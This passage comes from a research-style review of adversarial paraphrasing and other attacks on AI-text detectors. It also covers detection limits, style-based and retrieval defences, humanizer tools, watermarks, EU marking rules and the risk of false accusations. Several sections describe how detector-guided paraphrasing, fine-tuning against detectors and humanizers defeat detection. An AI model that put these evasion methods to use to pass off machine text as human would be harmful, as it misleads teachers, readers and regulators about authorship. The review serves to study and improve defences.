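Cheng and colleagues did not run a control in which the program picks at random from the same filtered candidates. Such a control could have separated the two explanations. If Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate still fell to nearly zero, the guidance would be unnecessary against that detector. The most plausible reading of the results is that unlikely words defeat the zero-shot detectors, and the guidance adds to the effect against trained ones. A shared picture of human writing cannot explain the watermark results,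 because the watermark test does not use one. Against watermarks, the guidance probably helps by leading the paraphraser to copy fewer of the original words.

### Later versions of the attack

Other teams have since used adversarial paraphrasing as a baseline for their own methods, but not always in its original form. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) used much the same weaker version as Wang and colleagues, in which a detector only chooses among four complete paraphrases. The detector was a RoBERTa model, and the chosen paraphrase also had to be close enough in meaning to the original. A poor result for this version would be weak evidence against the method that Cheng and colleagues tested.

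The results of Zhou and colleagues are harder to explain. They had Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, continue passages from Wikipedia for up to 200 tokens, and tested several kinds of paraphrasing on the output: plain, recursive and variants of adversarial paraphrasing. RoBERTa-Large caught 53.5% of the untouched texts at 1% false positives. After paraphrasing, it caught between 58.3% and 61.5%, so none of the methods lowered its detection rate, including the adversarial ones. The rates for RoBERTa-Base also rose. The other three detectors caught fewer texts after paraphrasing, but still far more than in the original study:

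| Deployed detector | Untouched Qwen3-8B text | After paraphrasing, range across all methods |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 53.5% | 58.3–61.5% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 58.0% | 58.4–69.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 81.6% | 39.1–45.5% |
| MAGE | 68.5% | 35.3–40.0% |
| RADAR | 66.0% | 53.6–56.8% |

Zhou and colleagues don't name the detector they used as a guide, but that choice is unlikely to be the reason. In the original test, all four guides brought RoBERTa-Large down to 1.3% or less and Fast-DetectGPT to 1.2% or less.

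The texts may be part of the reason, since the AI texts in MAGE come from models released by 2023 and its human texts are more varied than a set taken only from Wikipedia. Shill and Nandi found that for eight of their nine detectors, the model that wrote the text affected detection more than any attack they tried. Still, the original attack chooses every token to lower the guide's score, so it should lower that score for text from almost any model. If one of the RoBERTa detectors was the guide, a rise in its detection rate would suggest that Zhou and colleagues' version differs from the original in some important way, perhaps by choosing among complete paraphrases as Ranganath and Ramesh did. The near-zero rates that Cheng and colleagues reported for Fast-DetectGPT and the RoBERTa detectors may not hold for text from newer models.

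## What can still show where a text came from

How well any detector can do depends on how much AI and human writing differ. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies even to an ideal detector, one that knows exactly how likely a person or the model is to produce each text. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, take the probability that an AI text belongs to it and subtract the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest gap that any set can give. It is 0 if AI and human texts follow the same distribution, and 1 if no text could come from both. The limit is

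$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts catches at most 21% of AI texts, and one that wrongly flags half of human texts catches at most 70%. Averaging these maximum detection rates over all false-positive rates gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

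The formula doesn't show how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues' estimates shrank as language models improved, and they warned that attackers could reduce TV further by having a model imitate human writing. But in Cheng and colleagues' tests, TV was not small after adversarial paraphrasing, so the rewritten texts still differed a good deal from human ones. RoBERTa-Large had an AUC of 0.147 when it was also the guide. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.853, which under the formula requires a TV of at least about 0.46.

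### Many texts from one source

A signal too weak to classify a single text can be reliable across many texts from the same source. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain phrase appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts. Flagging every text that contains it would wrongly flag 40% of human texts. But among 100 texts from one source, the phrase should appear in about 60 if they are AI texts and about 40 if they are human. Flagging every source with the phrase in 52 or more texts would catch about 96% of AI sources and wrongly flag about 1% of human ones.

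*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proved the general result that if TV is above 0 for one sample, TV for a collection of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. The limit on AUC rises with it. The samples are sentences, so having longer texts makes detection easier, as does having more of them.

The simple calculation assumes that all the texts come from the same source and are independent of one another. If a student wrote nine essays and had a model write the tenth, the tenth would barely change the average. One person's essays also aren't independent, because someone who happens to like the phrase will use it repeatedly and look more like a machine with every essay counted. Comparing new work with the same person's earlier writing would reduce this risk.

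### Writing style as a signal

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested a detector based on writing style. A model trained to recognise a single author across different topics converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same author. The team gave the detector 100 samples from the source model, then tested it on Reddit comments. The table shows its AUC beside those of two zero-shot detectors. For the fine-tuning attacks, the team trained a model to prefer whichever of its own answers a detector scored as more human.

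| Attack | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned against the style-based detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Texts before any rewriting | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini in a given author's style | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
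| OUTFOX (prompts containing a detector's past verdicts) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler (a small style-transfer model) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The 100 samples gave the style-based detector an advantage over the other two, but they don't explain the result. A control detector that had the same samples but compared meaning instead of style averaged an AUC of only 0.73.

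Rivera Soto and colleagues did not test adversarial paraphrasing. The closest method they tested was fine-tuning against Fast-DetectGPT, which also uses a detector's scores to make text look human. It hardly affected the style-based detector. However, adversarial paraphrasing also passes the text through a second model. Passing text through GPT-4o-mini made no difference to the style-based detector, but passing it through DIPPER lowered the detector's AUC to 0.89.

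The team then built an attack aimed at style by training a paraphraser to imitate a particular person from writing samples while avoiding detection. On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors tested, including three based on style. Averaging each detector's scores over enough texts restored detection. Five texts were enough for blogs, but on Reddit, the source of the paraphraser's training data, the attack kept working up to about 50.

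These results weaken Cheng and colleagues' explanation that their attack transfers because good detectors converge on the same picture of human writing. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no single human style, because every writer has their own habits. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars can classify a text as human even when it doesn't resemble any actual person's writing.

Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend using several documents to judge a source, especially where a false accusation could do serious harm. Teachers often have a student's earlier essays, and websites have their users' past posts, but an employer with one cover letter from a stranger has nothing to compare it with.

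### Commercial detectors and humanizers

Cheng and colleagues tested only detectors from published research, but many schools and universities use commercial ones. Xu, Zhong and colleagues examined two of these, GPTZero and Pangram, in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026). A base model has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to act as an assistant. When the base version of Llama-3-8B continued a sentence written by a person, GPTZero put the probability of human authorship at 96.7% and Pangram at 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%.

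The two detectors had apparently learned to recognize the writing patterns of AI assistants rather than features common to all machine writing. The paraphraser in Cheng and colleagues' attack is an instruction-tuned model, so some of those patterns may survive the rewriting. Xu and colleagues compared several evasion methods but did not include this attack.

Humanizers are commercial tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) audited the outputs of 11 such tools from the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard. Seven commercial detectors had scored each output for how likely it was to be human-written. The tools' mean scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, and a tool named undetectable-ai had the lowest.

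Wang, Zhu and Chen also checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived. Each tool altered at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the 20 documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, but 9 of the 15 passages were sample phrases, rhetorical questions or similar text that can be reworded without necessarily becoming false. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the documents. A program did the checking, and the team used AI systems, not people, to confirm its accuracy. Readers can check for such errors against the source, although people also misquote.

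In a separate test, language models rewrote 92 passages by US federal agencies in stereotypical AI prose, and an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters then rewrote the results. The team asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, who had produced each text. Jev distinguished the human originals from the humanized versions with an AUC of 0.864, while Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and RADAR reached 0.65 to 0.69. But Jev also rated 24% of the human originals as more likely AI than human. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, it caught 57% of the humanized versions.

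### Training on the attack, or undoing it

Cheng and colleagues suggest adding adversarial paraphrases to the training examples for detectors, but they did not try it. This could help because the rewritten texts still differ from human writing. However, training RADAR against a paraphraser did not protect it from this attack. An attacker who can query the retrained detector freely can also use it to guide new paraphrases. Keeping the detector private would prevent that, but the detector would still have to recognise texts produced with guides that were not used in its training.

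Another approach is to reconstruct the text as it was before paraphrasing, which Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews trained a language model to do in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2025). A classifier first decides whether a text is a paraphrase. If it is, the model produces 100 possible originals, and the program gives an ordinary detector the one least similar in style. The test included paraphrased human texts, which the detectors were supposed to recognise as human. Across seven detectors and three kinds of writing, the mean AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The paper reports an average improvement of 22%, which is the average of the relative gains. A variant with a simpler way of recognising paraphrases made six of the seven detectors worse on scientific abstracts.

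Inversion works because paraphrasing models change text in consistent ways, which another model can learn to reverse. In adversarial paraphrasing, the guidance detector overrides some of these patterns, so inversion might recover less of the original. The 2025 experiments did not test this.

Shill and Nandi report what they call the opposite outcome. They paraphrased each text five times and scored the paraphrases, reasoning that an attacker can't control what a new paraphraser will write. With Fast-DetectGPT, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on texts that an attacker had already paraphrased. The two results are compatible because Shill and Nandi's further paraphrasing hid more of the original wording, whereas the inversion model learned to undo paraphrasing.

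### Searching a provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval, which searches a provider's past outputs for text that matches in meaning rather than wording. Adversarial paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it should leave most of this signal intact. A rewrite that changed the meaning enough to escape the search would often be useless to the person who wanted it. Cheng and colleagues did not test retrieval against their attack, so how well it would work is unknown.

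The search requires a provider to store its users' conversations, including private ones, and to let outsiders query them in some form. It also covers only that provider's models. Running the paraphraser on a home computer doesn't prevent retrieval if the original text came from a provider that keeps records, but if a local model wrote the original too, there is no record to find. A match can also mislead, because if a student wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar, the corrected essay would be in the records.

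Some newer watermarks also use units larger than tokens. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence as its basic unit and is designed to survive paraphrasing that reorders sentences. This avoids storing conversations, but the provider must still add the watermark when the model writes.

### Marking rules in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark what their AI systems generate. The marks must be machine-readable and, in the words of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the marks need only be as robust as is technically feasible, a text watermark that paraphrasing removes could presumably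 still comply if no more robust method were available.

The code of practice, published in June 2026, is voluntary. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it an adequate way to show compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith, though signing it is not conclusive proof. The Commission's final guidelines exempt translations, source code and short outputs from marking. They cover complete open-source systems but not open-source components, which include models, so a freely downloadable model like the paraphraser in Cheng and colleagues' attack may fall outside the rule.

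Signatories also agree to preserve existing marks in content that their systems transform. The passage quoted by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, refers to metadata, which is information attached to a file. Text copied from a chat window usually has no metadata, and the passage does not mention watermarks in a text's wording. Ordinary readers will find detection hard to use. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and restricts access to it to specialists.

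Anthropic is among the companies now adding text watermarks. Its watermark applies worldwide to Claude models launched after 2 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the mark does not identify the user and that other signatories will have their own watermarks. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Android Authority that its key gives only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text. The key cannot confirm that a person wrote the text or detect another company's model, and it works poorly on short samples.

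### Why a missing watermark or a high score is not proof

A text without a detectable watermark may have come from a local model, from an older model or from a company whose key the checker doesn't have. It may also be too short for a detector to find the watermark, or someone may have put it through adversarial paraphrasing, which hid most of the watermarks in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

Finding a watermark is stronger evidence, but it shows only that a model produced some of the wording. Axios notes that a press release written by a person could carry the watermark if Claude only tidied or translated it. Someone can also forge a watermark. Cheng and colleagues point out that watermark stealing can add a model's pattern to other text as well as remove it.

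Detectors have the same difficulty with mixed authorship. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separate the origin of a text's content from the origin of its wording. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 93.5% of texts written by a model and 83.0% of those texts after the same model rewrote them, but only 15.1% of human texts rewritten by a model. The last figure counts as a failure only if the rule bans AI-polished prose as well as AI-written essays.

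The attack also makes the remaining accusations less trustworthy. Suppose a university checks 1,000 honest essays and 50 AI-written essays that have all been through adversarial paraphrasing guided by RoBERTa-Large. At a 1% false positive rate, the MAGE and Fast-DetectGPT detectors would each wrongly flag 10 honest students. MAGE would catch about 7 of the 50 AI-written essays at the rate Cheng and colleagues measured, and Fast-DetectGPT would probably catch none.

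A detector set to flag 1% of human texts may flag a particular student's writing more often. When Shill and Nandi cut human texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of them at that setting. They also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test. Shill and Nandi advise against using detectors to punish individuals. A high score can be a reason to look at a student's drafts and earlier essays, or to ask the student to explain the argument, but it can't replace that evidence.
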